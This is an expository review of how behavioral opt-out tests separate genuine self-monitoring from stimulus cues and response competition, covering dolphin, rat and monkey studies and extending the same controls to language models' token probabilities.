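# Behavioral tests that separate self-monitoring from stimulus cues, in animals and language models

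## What is the difference between monitoring oneself and reading the task?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student shows it when she skips an exam question because she cannot recall the answer, and an animal may show it when it turns down a test it would probably fail. Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ across species, look for metacognition in animals by adding an opt-out, an option to decline an ordinary test. Researchers now offer the same choice to language models, the programs behind chatbots. A subject that opts out of the tests it would probably fail may have consulted its own knowledge, or it may have noticed that those tests looked hard.

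The animal work began in 1995, when J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua. On each trial Natua heard a tone and answered by touching a paddle. On half the trials the tone was 2,100 Hz, and the "High" paddle was correct. On the other half it varied between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and the "Low" paddle was correct. A third paddle, the opt-out, earned no food itself but replaced the current trial with an easy one, a tone of 1,200 Hz.

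Natua did well on low tones and worse as the pitch approached 2,100 Hz. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) puts his threshold, the pitch at which he could no longer tell low from high, at about 2,080 Hz. His opt-outs peaked near 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. On easy trials he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009, in *Animal Metacognition*). On hard trials he slowed down, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know each trial's pitch rated this hesitation, and their ratings varied with pitch much as his opt-outs did.

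Natua could have learned to touch the third paddle whenever he heard a pitch just below 2,100 Hz. The hard tones were all in that range, and they had brought him mistakes and timeouts, while the third paddle led to an easy trial. This habit would produce the same curve even if he did not monitor his own uncertainty.

Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, proposed a way to test whether a dolphin opts out because it is unsure or because it has a habit tied to pitch. The experimenter raises all the tones, so that the dolphin must now tell 3,100 Hz from tones between 2,200 and 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that opts out when unsure should avoid tones just below 3,100 Hz straight away, whereas one with a habit tied to pitch would have to learn by trial and error which of the new tones bring poor rewards.

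Smith, Jackson and Church think it was never plausible that Natua opted out from a habit tied to pitch. He could not reliably tell 2,085 Hz from 2,100 Hz, so they doubt that he heard a separate "in-between" pitch to which a habit could attach. They point out that someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing reports that she doesn't know, not that she heard a special type of sound. This is a good reply to the idea of a habit tied to one exact pitch, but it is weaker against a habit tied to a blurred impression of pitch, because tones that sound almost like the high one can still have a poor record of reward. Models of response strength, which work from such blurred impressions, can reproduce this pattern of opting out.

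### Two distinctions

What counts as self-monitoring in the dolphin depends on which of two distinctions we mean, and the literature sometimes conflates them.

One difference concerns what a mental representation is about. A tone or picture produces an internal representation of itself, which Crystal and Foote call the primary representation. Much behavior requires only this. For example, an animal in a memory test can judge a picture old or new by how familiar it seems. Crystal and Foote's *Metacognition in animals* defines metacognition as requiring a secondary representation, which operates on the primary one, as when a person knows that she does not know an answer. They add that sensing a bodily state does not qualify. An animal that eats because it is hungry is responding to an internal state, but not to what it knows or fails to know.

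The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes the same distinction, calling first-order states "world-directed" and metacognitive ones "self-directed." Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, give the example of comparing two lines. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, while the thought that I am uncertain whether it is longer is higher-order because it is about another thought. They stress that control is not enough for metacognition, since attention directs perception but nobody supposes that attention is a thought about perception.

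Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible decisions rather than just following conditioned habits, but they deny that opting out is metacognitive. On their account, a monkey facing a hard choice foresees that neither answer is likely to earn a reward and that a dull timeout will probably follow, so opting out looks better. The monkey opts out because it is uncertain, but it does not represent its uncertainty. A first-order explanation is any account of apparent self-monitoring that needs only representations of the stimulus or the task. Second-order monitoring means basing a response on a representation of one's own cognitive state, such as whether one remembers.

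Hampton's distinction concerns who has the information. Suppose a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You would search your memory to see whether the title came to mind. Now suppose you are a psychologist and a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. You would say yes, and probably be right, without searching your memory for the answer. You would rely on your training, your record with such questions and what you know about six-year-olds. Your friend knows these things too, so his guess about your success would be about as good as yours.

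A public cue is information about likely success that an outside observer could use as well as the subject can. A private cue is information about likely success that only the subject has, such as the strength of its own memory. In Natua's experiment the pitch was a public cue, since anyone with a frequency meter could have predicted which trials he would get wrong.

Hampton's distinction is the easier of the two to test, because an experimenter can compare the subject's choices with what an outsider could have predicted. But showing that a subject uses private cues does not settle whether it engages in second-order monitoring. A monkey whose memory of a picture has faded might choose the opt-out only because no memory draws it toward any answer. The cue would be private, but nothing in the monkey would represent the state of its memory. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition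 in nonhuman primates*, report a similar worry from the psychologist Josef Perner, who considers the biggest obstacle in this field to be separating being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

### Four criteria and four sources of control

Hampton uses the word metacognition broadly, for any performance that meets four criteria:

1. The subject performs a primary task that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency.
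2. Its performance varies, so that there is something to track.
3. The subject also makes a second observable response, such as opting out or studying for longer.
4. The experimenter checks whether the second response goes with success or failure on the primary task.

The check in the last criterion is most convincing when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for example by testing it on material it has never seen. Natua met all four criteria. A student who spends more time on the longest chapters of a textbook also meets them, although anyone could make the same plan by counting pages. Meeting the criteria shows that a subject regulates its behavior well, but not how it does so.

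Hampton describes four possible causes of opting out. One is introspection, and each of the other three has an experimental control meant to rule it out.

Environmental cues are features of the stimulus or the test conditions that correlate with difficulty. Pitch was one such cue for Natua. In other experiments, the cue might be the similarity of two pictures, or the delay between seeing a picture and having to pick it out again. An itch or a sudden noise could also be a cue if it regularly impaired the animal's performance. The control is to change the stimuli or conditions and see whether the animal still opts out of the harder tests immediately. Success rules out only the cues that changed. For example, if longer delays make both the old and the new task harder, an animal could apply a rule about delays from the old task to the new one.

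The subject's own behavior is another possible cue. Monkeys often look back and forth between the pictures before choosing, and animals tend to be slower when they are about to make a mistake. Hampton argues that an animal may dither simply because it has no answer ready. Without knowing that it has no answer, it can still learn that tests on which it dithers tend to go badly, and opt out of them. Smith, Jackson and Church see the dolphin Natua's head-waggling as something like an expression of uncertainty, while Hampton sees it as a cue that would have let Natua opt out without any uncertainty. Experimenters can control for this cue by having the animal choose whether to take the test before it appears, when there are no answers yet to dither over.

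In response competition, a subject opts out more often only because all the responses are available at once and no answer is strongly favored. On an easy trial, Natua was strongly drawn to the "Low" paddle and chose it. On a hard trial, neither answer drew him strongly, so he could choose the third paddle by default. Hampton compares this to a rat in a maze that explores little simply because it knows where the food is and goes straight there. To exclude this explanation, the experimenter separates the choice to opt out from the choice of answer by offering the opt-out either before or after the test. Offering it before is better, because a subject that judges its performance afterwards has already felt how long it took to answer.

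The remaining explanation is introspection, in which the subject opts out because it perceives its own uncertainty or the weakness of its memory. No experiment tests for this directly in an animal that cannot talk. Hampton thinks we can probably infer it only by ruling out the alternatives, and calls the list of them "unlikely to be exhaustive." The list omits the risk appraisal that Carruthers and Williams describe, so ruling out everything on it would not be enough to establish introspection.

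Hampton assessed a selection of well-known experiments against the list. Introspection was a possible explanation for each experiment, but each also had at least one possible rival explanation, except Hampton's own 2001 study of memory in rhesus monkeys. Hampton only tentatively favored introspection for that study.

### The accuracy standard

Before Hampton's review, researchers mostly judged such experiments by a standard that Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth introduced in 1999, in work with pigeons. As Crystal and Foote state it, the subject should opt out more often as the tests get harder, and it should be more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take. This difference in accuracy, called the chosen-forced advantage, should widen with difficulty. Inman and Shettleworth also wanted the subject to choose before seeing the test.

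In a hypothetical experiment, a subject faces 100 two-choice memory tests that look equally hard to any observer. It remembers the answers to 60 and has to guess on the other 40. If it must take every test, it gets about 80 right, the 60 it remembers and half of its guesses. If it can opt out of exactly the 40 it has forgotten, it scores 100% on the rest. If it opts out of 40 at random, it still scores about 80% on the rest. Only a subject with some access to what it remembers should gain from being able to opt out.

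The comparison has to hold among equally hard tests. When tests differ visibly in difficulty, a subject can also raise its average by using only public cues to avoid the ones that look hard. The gap should also grow as tests get harder, since very easy tests leave few failures to avoid.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal applied the standard to rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting between two and eight seconds and had to classify it as short or long. A correct answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one none. On some trials, before the levers for answering became available, the rat could opt out and take three pellets for certain. On other trials it had to answer. The rats opted out more often when the noise was close to the middle of the range, and their accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty when they had to take the test than when they chose to. This met the standard of the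 time for metacognition. Two years later Crystal and Foote no longer counted the pattern as evidence of metacognition, because a response-strength model with no secondary representation could produce both parts of it.

This line of research began with a 1999 study of pigeons. Crystal (2019) describes the study as suggesting that pigeons may show signs of metacognition, a conclusion that later research called into question. Hampton counts it among the negative results.

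### Who has to prove what

Crystal and Foote put the burden of proof on anyone who claims metacognition. They argue that researchers should not appeal to secondary representations if primary ones can account for the data. They cite Morgan's canon, a rule set out by the British scientist Conwy Lloyd Morgan in 1894, under which one must not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" when a lower one would do.

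Most people now read Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Morgan called simplicity "no necessary criterion" of truth. Others read the canon as a guard against attributing human traits to animals. Simplicity also depends on what one counts. Attributing fewer mental processes to chimpanzees than to humans may look simple, but it can require an extra evolutionary change to explain why two close relatives differ.

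The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out that a statistical null hypothesis is the default because of the design of the experiment and the mathematics of the test. The simpler account, that the animal is only using cues, has no such backing, so anyone who treats it as the default needs to give a reason.

Opt-out tests need to rule out stimulus cues mainly because associative learning is so widespread, rather than because it is a simpler explanation than self-monitoring. Nearly all vertebrates learn by association, so the animals would probably learn which stimuli lead to poor rewards whether or not they can monitor themselves. A test that leaves such cues in place therefore can't distinguish self-monitoring from association. But finding a cue does not prove that metacognition is absent, since humans may also use external cues when they judge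 their own knowledge, as Subias and colleagues observe. Their review reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that association cannot fully explain the results. The evidence for capuchin monkeys remains unclear.

### Language models and the four controls

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model uses these token probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are typically billions of numbers. Pretraining sets the weights by having the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts them, often with sample answers and rewards for good ones, which shapes how the model answers, refuses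 and expresses doubt. The weights normally stay fixed during a test. Earlier text in a conversation can change what the model does next, but the model keeps nothing from its trials once the conversation ends, whereas an animal can learn over many sessions which choices are rewarded. The model's habits of opting out come largely from training.

A model might decline to name the birthplace of an obscure chemist because it has no such fact stored and something in its processing registers the lack. It might also decline because the question resembles others that post-training taught it to decline, in which case an outsider who had seen those questions could have predicted the refusal. The same two kinds of explanation apply to Natua's use of the third paddle, where the possible cue was pitch rather than obscurity.

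Comparative psychologists have developed four controls for such cases. A transfer test offers the opt-out in a new task, without training the subject to use it there, to see whether opting out depended on the old stimuli. In a prospective judgment, the subject chooses to take or decline a test before seeing it, so neither hesitation over the answers nor response competition can guide the choice. With deferred and rearranged feedback, the subject receives rewards and penalties after a block of trials, out of the order in which it earned them, so it cannot easily learn which stimuli are poorly rewarded. The fourth control separates confidence from difficulty by using tests in which the subject's own confidence and the apparent difficulty of the question would lead to different choices.

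## How can a subject pass an opt-out test without monitoring itself?

A simulated animal that represents nothing about its own mind can meet Inman and Shettleworth's accuracy standard. *The comparative study of metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2008) describes one built from ordinary assumptions about learning and habit. J. David Smith, who had led the dolphin experiment, thought that some animals do monitor their uncertainty. His team wanted to know which experimental practices left room for simpler explanations, and they criticized two common ones. Rewarding the opt-out directly gives an animal a reason to choose it that is unrelated to uncertainty. Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests does not rule out the possibility that the animal is merely avoiding stimuli that have rarely led to a reward.

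### The response-strength model

The model is easiest to explain with Foote and Crystal's experiment, in which rats had to classify a noise as short or long. On a scale from 0 for the shortest noise to 1 for the longest, the boundary between short and long is 0.5.

The rat can respond only to its impression of a noise's length, and that impression is a little off, by a different amount each time. A noise at 0.4 might seem like 0.33 on one trial and 0.52 on the next.

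Each impression gives every available response a strength, which is how strongly it attracts the rat, and the rat makes the strongest response. Training has made "short" strongest for the shortest noises and "long" strongest for the longest. Each strength decays exponentially as the noise becomes less like that extreme, a standard assumption about trained responses. Opting out earns the same reward whatever the noise, so Smith's team gave it the same fairly low strength for every noise.

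Suppose that a perceived value of x gives "short" a strength of exp(-4x) and "long" a strength of exp(-4(1-x)), while opting out always has a strength of 0.25. At x = 0, "short" has a strength of 1, so the rat chooses it. At x = 0.5, each answer has a strength of only about 0.14, so the rat opts out. "Short" drops to 0.25 at x = ln(4)/4, or about 0.35, and by symmetry "long" drops to 0.25 at about 0.65. The rat therefore opts out whenever it perceives a noise as between 0.35 and 0.65.

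Suppose the rat repeatedly hears a noise with a true value of 0.4, so that "short" is always correct, and its perceptual errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its impression falls in the opt-out range on about 70% of trials. On about 30% the impression is below 0.35, and the rat correctly answers "short." On about 0.6% it is above 0.65, and the rat wrongly answers "long." The rat is therefore right on about 98% of the tests it chooses to take. When it has to answer, it says "short" whenever the impression is below 0.5, so it is right 84% of the time.

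The gap arises because the opt-out range covers the impressions that lead to most mistakes. A forced rat goes wrong when an error of one standard deviation carries its impression from 0.4 past 0.5. A rat that can opt out goes wrong only if the impression gets past 0.65, which takes an error of about 2.5 standard deviations. The same calculation for other noises gives this:

| True value | Opts out | Correct on chosen tests | Correct on forced tests |
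|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 32% | over 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 98% | 84% |
| 0.45 | 83% | 88% | 69% |

As the noises get harder, opt-outs become more common and the chosen-forced advantage grows from almost nothing to 19 percentage points. The simulated rat therefore meets both parts of the accuracy standard, even though it only compares three strengths.

The simulated rat gains from choosing because its choice depends on that trial's impression, which is a private cue. It isn't relying on a public cue. Every test in a row of the table uses the same noise, so an observer who timed the stimuli would rate those tests equally hard. The chosen-forced advantage is therefore still good evidence of private cues, but not of second-order monitoring.

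Crystal and Foote stress that the response-strength model differs from a habit like the one suspected in Natua, which would make opting out most attractive near the hard stimuli. In the model, opting out is no more attractive there than elsewhere. Opt-outs cluster in the middle of the scale because the other responses are weak there, so opting out wins the competition between responses. An experiment designed to break a habit tied to particular stimuli can leave this mechanism intact, and Crystal and Foote argue that transfer tests do.

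Crystal and Foote also apply the model to memory, including Hampton's 2001 study, which Crystal says came to be considered the field's gold standard. Hampton's monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, either took a memory test on it or opted out for a less preferred food. Crystal and Foote replace the scale of noises with the fading of the memory. As the delay grows, the memory's pull weakens until it is weaker than the constant pull of opting out. Hampton also left out the picture on some trials, and the monkeys tended to opt out of those. Crystal and Foote argue that the only memory trace on those trials would have come from the previous trial and would have had a very long time to fade.

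This extension of the model requires a further assumption beyond those in the rat example. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared, so there were no answers on the screen to compete with the opt-out. In the model, the strength of the "take the test" response must instead depend on the fading memory trace. This is still a first-order explanation, but it assumes that the animal has learned to avoid the test when the trace is weak.

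### How an unrewarded opt-out can pay

If subjects opt out because of rewards, removing the rewards should make them opt out less. Michael Beran and colleagues tested this in 2006 with two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw between one and nine circles and judged whether there were more or fewer than a central number. They could also move a joystick down to a question mark, which ended the trial and started the next one. Choosing it earned no food, hint or easy trial. The monkeys still chose it most often for numbers near the center.

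Crystal and Foote think that rewards still influenced the monkeys' choices. In earlier experiments these monkeys had received food for moving the joystick down, so the movement itself could have remained attractive to them. Opting out may also have been rewarded indirectly. A correct answer earned one pellet and a wrong one brought a 20-second timeout, so a monkey that avoided mistakes by opting out reached its next pellet sooner.

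To check this, Crystal and Foote simulated the task with a flat opt-out strength, which they varied from 0 to 1. They allowed two seconds for looking and responding and one second between trials. As the strength increased, food per minute rose to a peak and then fell. An animal sensitive to its rate of food could therefore settle on a useful opt-out strength, even though opting out never earned food directly.

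A monkey that earns ten pellets a minute misses about 3.3 pellets during a 20-second timeout after a wrong answer. If it has an even chance of being right, answering gains it half a pellet on average but loses it about 1.7 pellets through timeouts. At this rate of earning, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 77%.

Smith and colleagues call the food-rate argument mistaken. A monkey that opted out of every trial would never eat, and one that opted out of easy trials would only delay its food. Opting out speeds up rewards if the animal saves it for hard trials, so they conclude that the animal must already be monitoring difficulty or its risk of error. They are right that the rate of food can't explain which trials a monkey opts out of, but in the simulation it only has to set the height of the flat line. The opt-outs are selective because the answers lose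 strength on hard trials.

Their evidence from capuchin monkeys is harder to rebut. Beran's team had six capuchins judge whether displays were sparse or dense. In one version the monkeys could opt out of the intermediate displays, and in another they could earn a reward by classifying these as "middle." The capuchins readily learned to use "middle" but hardly ever opted out. The researchers then lengthened the timeout to 90 seconds and removed the easiest displays, which made opting out much more valuable. Five of the six still almost never opted out.

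If the rate of food sets the strength of opting out, that strength should have gone up. One could make the model fit the results by giving capuchins an opt-out strength near zero, but then the food rate isn't having the effect that Crystal and Foote propose. Smith and colleagues go further and conclude that "middle" responses are associative while opting out depends on a different psychological signal. That conclusion is less secure, because a correct "middle" response earned food directly and an opt-out did not.

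### Payoffs and learning

The response-strength model doesn't explain why opting out should have one strength rather than another. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) offer an explanation in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?* In their behavioral economic model, perception is noisy, as before. The animal learns the average reward each response brings for each impression of the stimulus, and makes the response with the highest average reward.

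Foote and Crystal's rats earned six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and three for opting out. A pure guess also averaged three, so a rat that simply maximized pellets would never do better by opting out. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore add risk aversion, the well-documented preference of many animals for a certain reward over a gamble with the same average. They raise the number of pellets to a power below 1, so that doubling the pellets less than doubles their value. The power that best fits the rats is 0.46, which makes six pellets worth only about 1.4 times as much as three. A rat that values pellets this way should opt out whenever its chance of being right is below about 73%.

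The model fits the rats' data imperfectly. It predicts too few opt-outs on the easiest noises, and it predicts higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones at every duration, whereas the rats showed this advantage only on the hardest tests. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that their model looks more metacognitive than the rats do.

Jozefowiez and colleagues' model fit memory tests less well. Their first version predicted that opt-outs would increase and then decrease as the delay got longer, but Hampton's monkeys kept opting out more. They fixed this by letting the simulated animal use the length of the delay as well as its memory. But the delay is a public cue, so the revised model no longer depends on the state of memory alone. Jozefowiez and colleagues think the revised model fits one of Hampton's monkeys, which opted out more after longer delays but was no more accurate on the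 tests it chose than on those it was forced to take.

An animal also has to learn these payoffs. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, used a simple model of reinforcement learning in which an animal keeps a running value for each response to each stimulus. After every outcome, the value moves a little toward what the animal has just received. Suppose a pellet counts as 1, a timeout as -2 and an opt-out as 0. The value of a response that is right 90% of the time will settle near 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7. If the response is right only 60% of the time, its value will settle near 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2, and opting out is then the better choice, even though it has never earned a pellet.

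Le Pelley was responding to a 2010 study by Justin Couchman and colleagues, in which monkeys faced the hardest trials only when their rewards were delayed. Couchman's team argued that associative learning could not explain why the monkeys opted out under those conditions. Le Pelley's model reproduced the study's key findings, along with several other results that researchers had cited against associative models.

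Even if rewards can work this indirectly, *Reinforcement and Metacognition* (Jozefowiez and colleagues, 2009) argues that researchers shouldn't aim for an experiment with no rewards for opting out, because even a subject that monitors itself perfectly would opt out only when it gains something by doing so. The paper gives the example of a quiz show whose host asks which of two soccer teams won a European championship. A correct answer wins $1,000, while a wrong answer and "don't know" both lead to the next question. A contestant who knows that she knows nothing about soccer should still guess, because she might win the money and has nothing to lose.

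Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that rewards explain why an animal chooses at all, and that researchers should ask what information it uses to choose. They compare this with counting experiments. An animal picks the larger group of dots to get a reward, but the researcher still has to find out whether it is using the number of dots or something correlated with it. This seems right, and it means that neither finding a reward nor removing one can settle whether an animal monitors itself.

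### What a good fit can settle

Researchers often describe opting out with signal-detection models, which arrange impressions along a scale and place cutoffs between the responses. Smith and colleagues, who have a similar model, argue that a good fit doesn't show what the scale stands for or how the subject sets its cutoffs. The same model would fit a person who reports conscious doubt, with degrees of confidence along the scale. They therefore object when some critics take a good fit to mean that the behavior must be simple and associative.

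A second rat could monitor its own confidence and opt out when that confidence is low, with cutoffs that happen to lie at 0.35 and 0.65. Given the same impressions, the two rats would behave identically on every trial, so no amount of data from this task could distinguish them. Any opt-out strength s between about 0.14 and 1 corresponds to a pair of cutoffs, at -ln(s)/4 and 1 + ln(s)/4.

The same ambiguity applies to people. In 1997 Wendy Shields, Smith and David Washburn asked monkeys and humans whether two patches of dots had the same density, and let them opt out. The two species' response patterns correlated at 0.98. Someone who thinks the humans were monitoring their uncertainty therefore can't easily treat a good associative fit as proof that the monkeys were not. Jozefowiez and colleagues agree that the two species' results should be interpreted the same way, but suggest that the human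 results may not require metacognition either.

They also argue that if an associative model failed, this would prove nothing about metacognition, because someone might develop a better one. They think proof would require a working model of metacognition that fits the data better than its rivals, and in 2009 they knew of none. But when two models predict the same choices, as they do for the two rats, neither can fit those choices better than the other.

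The response-strength model shows that an animal can meet the accuracy standard without second-order monitoring, since one working example is enough to show this. Showing that real rats work this way would require a task in which the rival accounts predict different choices. Crystal and Foote allow for the possibility of such a task. If even a few tasks turned out to require metacognition, they would support reinterpreting the older results as metacognitive too, rather than giving each a separate simple explanation.

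### Response competition between tokens

The same kind of competition can occur when a language model chooses a token. The model first gives every possible token a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

A multiple-choice question might have four answers and an opt-out token whose score is always 1. If the model strongly favors one answer, with scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the probability of opting out is e^1 / (e^3 + 3 + e^1), or about 11%. If the model only slightly favors one answer, with scores of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the probability is e^1 / (e^0.5 + 3 + e^1), or about 37%. The opt-out is then the most likely token, ahead of the favored answer at 22%. Its probability has more than tripled, although its score hasn't changed and nothing in the calculation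 represents what the model knows.

If the program always picks the most probable token, this becomes the rat's rule that the strongest response wins, and the model opts out whenever its best answer scores below 1. If the program instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, removing the opt-out doesn't change the answers' relative probabilities. Over repeated runs of a single question, the model's answers are therefore equally accurate whether or not it can opt out. The rat, by contrast, was more accurate when it could opt out, even on repeats of the same noise, because its error of perception differed each time.

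But the chosen-forced advantage returns across a mixture of questions. Suppose half the questions have the first set of scores and half the second, and the favored answer is always correct. When the model must answer, it gets about 87% of the first kind right and 35% of the second, an average of 61%. When it can opt out, it answers more of the first kind than of the second, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to about 66%.

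An experiment can look for this kind of competition by varying the number of answers. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* varies that number for another purpose, in a design based on Smith's animal work. It compares humans with language models, including OpenAI's now superseded GPT-4, on general-knowledge questions that are open-ended or offer two or four choices. The chance of guessing correctly is almost zero for open-ended questions, 25% with four choices and 50% with two. Anyone can see how many choices there are, so confidence that depended only on that number would be following a public cue.

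Response competition predicts, though, that adding an answer to a question can make a subject opt out less often. Suppose the question with scores of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 gets a fifth answer that also scores 0. The question becomes harder to guess, but the probability of opting out falls from 37% to about 32% because the new answer takes a share of the total probability. A subject that monitored its chance of success would have no reason to opt out less. The test works only if the extra answer doesn't change the other scores, which researchers can check if they have access to them.

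Being able to read a language model's scores is an advantage over work with animals, whose response strengths nobody can observe. But adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an opt-out score is constant only relative to some reference, such as the scores of tokens unrelated to the question. If the opt-out score rises against that reference on questions the model would get wrong, response competition cannot fully explain the opt-outs. The rise could still come from public cues that the model learned to follow in post-training.

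## What does it rule out when an animal opts out correctly in a new task?

A habit tied to the old stimuli should fail at first in a transfer test, whereas an animal that opts out when unsure should decline the right tests from the start. How much a success rules out depends on how much the experimenter changed. Raising all of Natua's tones by 1,000 Hz would break a habit tied to particular pitches, but he could still follow a rule such as "opt out when the tone is almost as high as the highest one." Switching perceptual tasks, say from judging size to judging brightness, makes rules about size useless. But if both tasks involve finding the odd picture among four, an animal can still opt out whenever all four look alike. To break that rule, the experimenter needs a different kind of task, such as a memory test that shows the same four pictures every time. Even then, both kinds of task might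 share some signs of difficulty, including signs in the animal's own behavior.

### Transfer in rhesus monkeys

Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, gave four monkeys the opt-out in two familiar tasks without training them to use it there. One was two-choice discrimination learning, in which a monkey learns by trial and error which of two stimuli earns a reward, so it can't know the answer the first time it sees a pair. The other was a matching task with mirror images. The monkeys opted out significantly less often on trials where they might have known the answer.

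In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace used bets instead of an opt-out. Their monkeys answered a question and then, before learning whether they were right, chose a high or a low bet. A high bet won three tokens after a correct answer and lost three after a wrong one, while a low bet always won one. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food. If a monkey's chance of being right is p, a high bet wins 3p - 3(1 - p) tokens on average, which is more than the low bet's one token only when p is above two thirds.

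These monkeys learned to bet in perceptual tasks, then bet sensibly straight away in a new perceptual task and in a memory task. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox that also reviews the monkey work, describes the memory task. A monkey saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine, so a blind guess would be right only 11% of the time. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors.

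The longest series of transfers comes from Hampton's laboratory at Emory University. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown (2015) first had twelve monkeys find a circle of a fixed size among four. The other three were identical to each other and either larger or smaller than the target. At the hardest of the five difficulty levels, however, all four circles were the same size, and the computer counted one of them as correct.

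Each test appeared with a check mark for taking it and, on two thirds of trials, a thumbs-down for opting out. A correct answer earned two pellets, a wrong one earned none and brought a timeout, and opting out always earned one pellet. Even ignoring the timeouts, taking the test earned more pellets on average than opting out only if the monkey's chance of being right was above 50%, and at the hardest level that chance was 25%.

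Eight of the twelve monkeys learned to opt out much more often at the hardest level than at the easiest, after at least 20 sessions of 180 trials. Brown then taught those eight a new discrimination without the opt-out, until they were right on at least 85% of the easiest tests. She then added the opt-out and analyzed only the first session with it. She repeated this for the brightness of squares, the length of arcs and the rotation of dot patterns.

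The monkeys then did a memory task. A monkey saw one of four familiar pictures, waited between 0.2 and 48 seconds, and had to find it again among the same four. Longer delays made the test harder, but the four pictures were always the same, so a monkey could not use their similarity to identify the hard tests. In the last experiment, the monkeys had to choose, before the four pictures appeared, whether to take the memory test.

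The table gives p-values for the first session of each transfer. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

| New task | Monkeys | Opting out varied with difficulty | Hardest against easiest level | Chosen against forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | .08 | .13 | .09 |
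| Arc length | 7 | .06 | below .05 | .22 |
| Rotation | 7 | below .05 | below .05 | below .05 |
| Memory, opt-out shown with the test | 7 | below .01 | below .01 | .06 |
| Memory, opt-out shown before the test | 6 | below .01 | .06 | .12 |

The monkeys did poorly on the brightness task, opting out on 69% of the trials that allowed it, up from 40% in the size task. Two of them opted out every time. Without those two, opting out did vary significantly with difficulty. Brown suggests that the monkeys may have found it jarring to see the thumbs-down in a new setting, and that this wore off as they saw it in more tasks. But the groups are small, and a drop in p-value from .06 to just under .05 is weak evidence of improvement. The transfer to the memory task is the clearest.

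Two details limit what the perceptual transfers can rule out. In the original size task, the monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take, but this advantage disappeared when Brown compared tests of the same difficulty (p = .79). They gained by avoiding the levels that looked hard, which they could have done with public cues alone. Also, the hardest tests in all four perceptual tasks showed four identical pictures, so the monkeys could have succeeded by opting out whenever the pictures all looked alike.

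Animals could also learn something during a test of "immediate" transfer. A session of 180 trials offers the opt-out 24 times at each level, and the outcome follows each choice right away. The monkeys had needed at least 20 sessions to learn the opt-out, so it seems unlikely that they could relearn it from scratch in one, but they might have adjusted an old habit. Couchman and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, addressed this possibility by combining transfer with delayed feedback.

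### How a flat tendency transfers

In the response-strength model, the opt-out has a constant pull that isn't tied to any stimulus, so the animal doesn't have to relearn anything when the stimuli change. Crystal and Foote work out what should happen in three cases.

The simplest new tests extend an old task. For example, an animal that has practiced a memory test with some delays is then tested with different ones. Its memory weakens as the delay grows, so it opts out more often, as the monkeys in Hampton's 2001 study did when he introduced longer delays.

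In another case, the animal has practiced both tasks but has been able to opt out in only one. Training in the other task has already made its tendency to answer strong for easy stimuli and weak for hard ones. When the opt-out is added to that task, it is the stronger response only on the hard tests, so the animal seems to have transferred an understanding of its own uncertainty. Brown's monkeys were in this position because they had learned each discrimination before they could decline it, and so were Washburn's, with their two familiar tasks. When a monkey first sees a pair of stimuli, neither has brought it any reward, so the opt-out can be the stronger response. Once one of them has brought food, the monkey's tendency to choose that stimulus grows and it stops opting out.

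Crystal and Foote assume that all the answers are weak in a task the animal has never practiced, so the animal should opt out on every test. They reason the same way about the trials on which Hampton left out the picture.

These cases lie on a continuum, as the simulated rat with the noises shows. When fully trained, it opted out of noises it perceived as between 0.35 and 0.65 on the scale from shortest to longest. Suppose each answer has half its former strength in a less practiced task, while the opt-out's strength stays at 0.25. "Short" now falls to 0.25 at ln(2)/4, or about 0.17, so the rat opts out between 0.17 and 0.83. It declines a stimulus at 0.3 about 90% of the time, up from 32%. When it has to answer, it is right as often as before, because halving both strengths doesn't change which is greater. If the answers have less than a quarter of their former strength, the rat declines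 everything.

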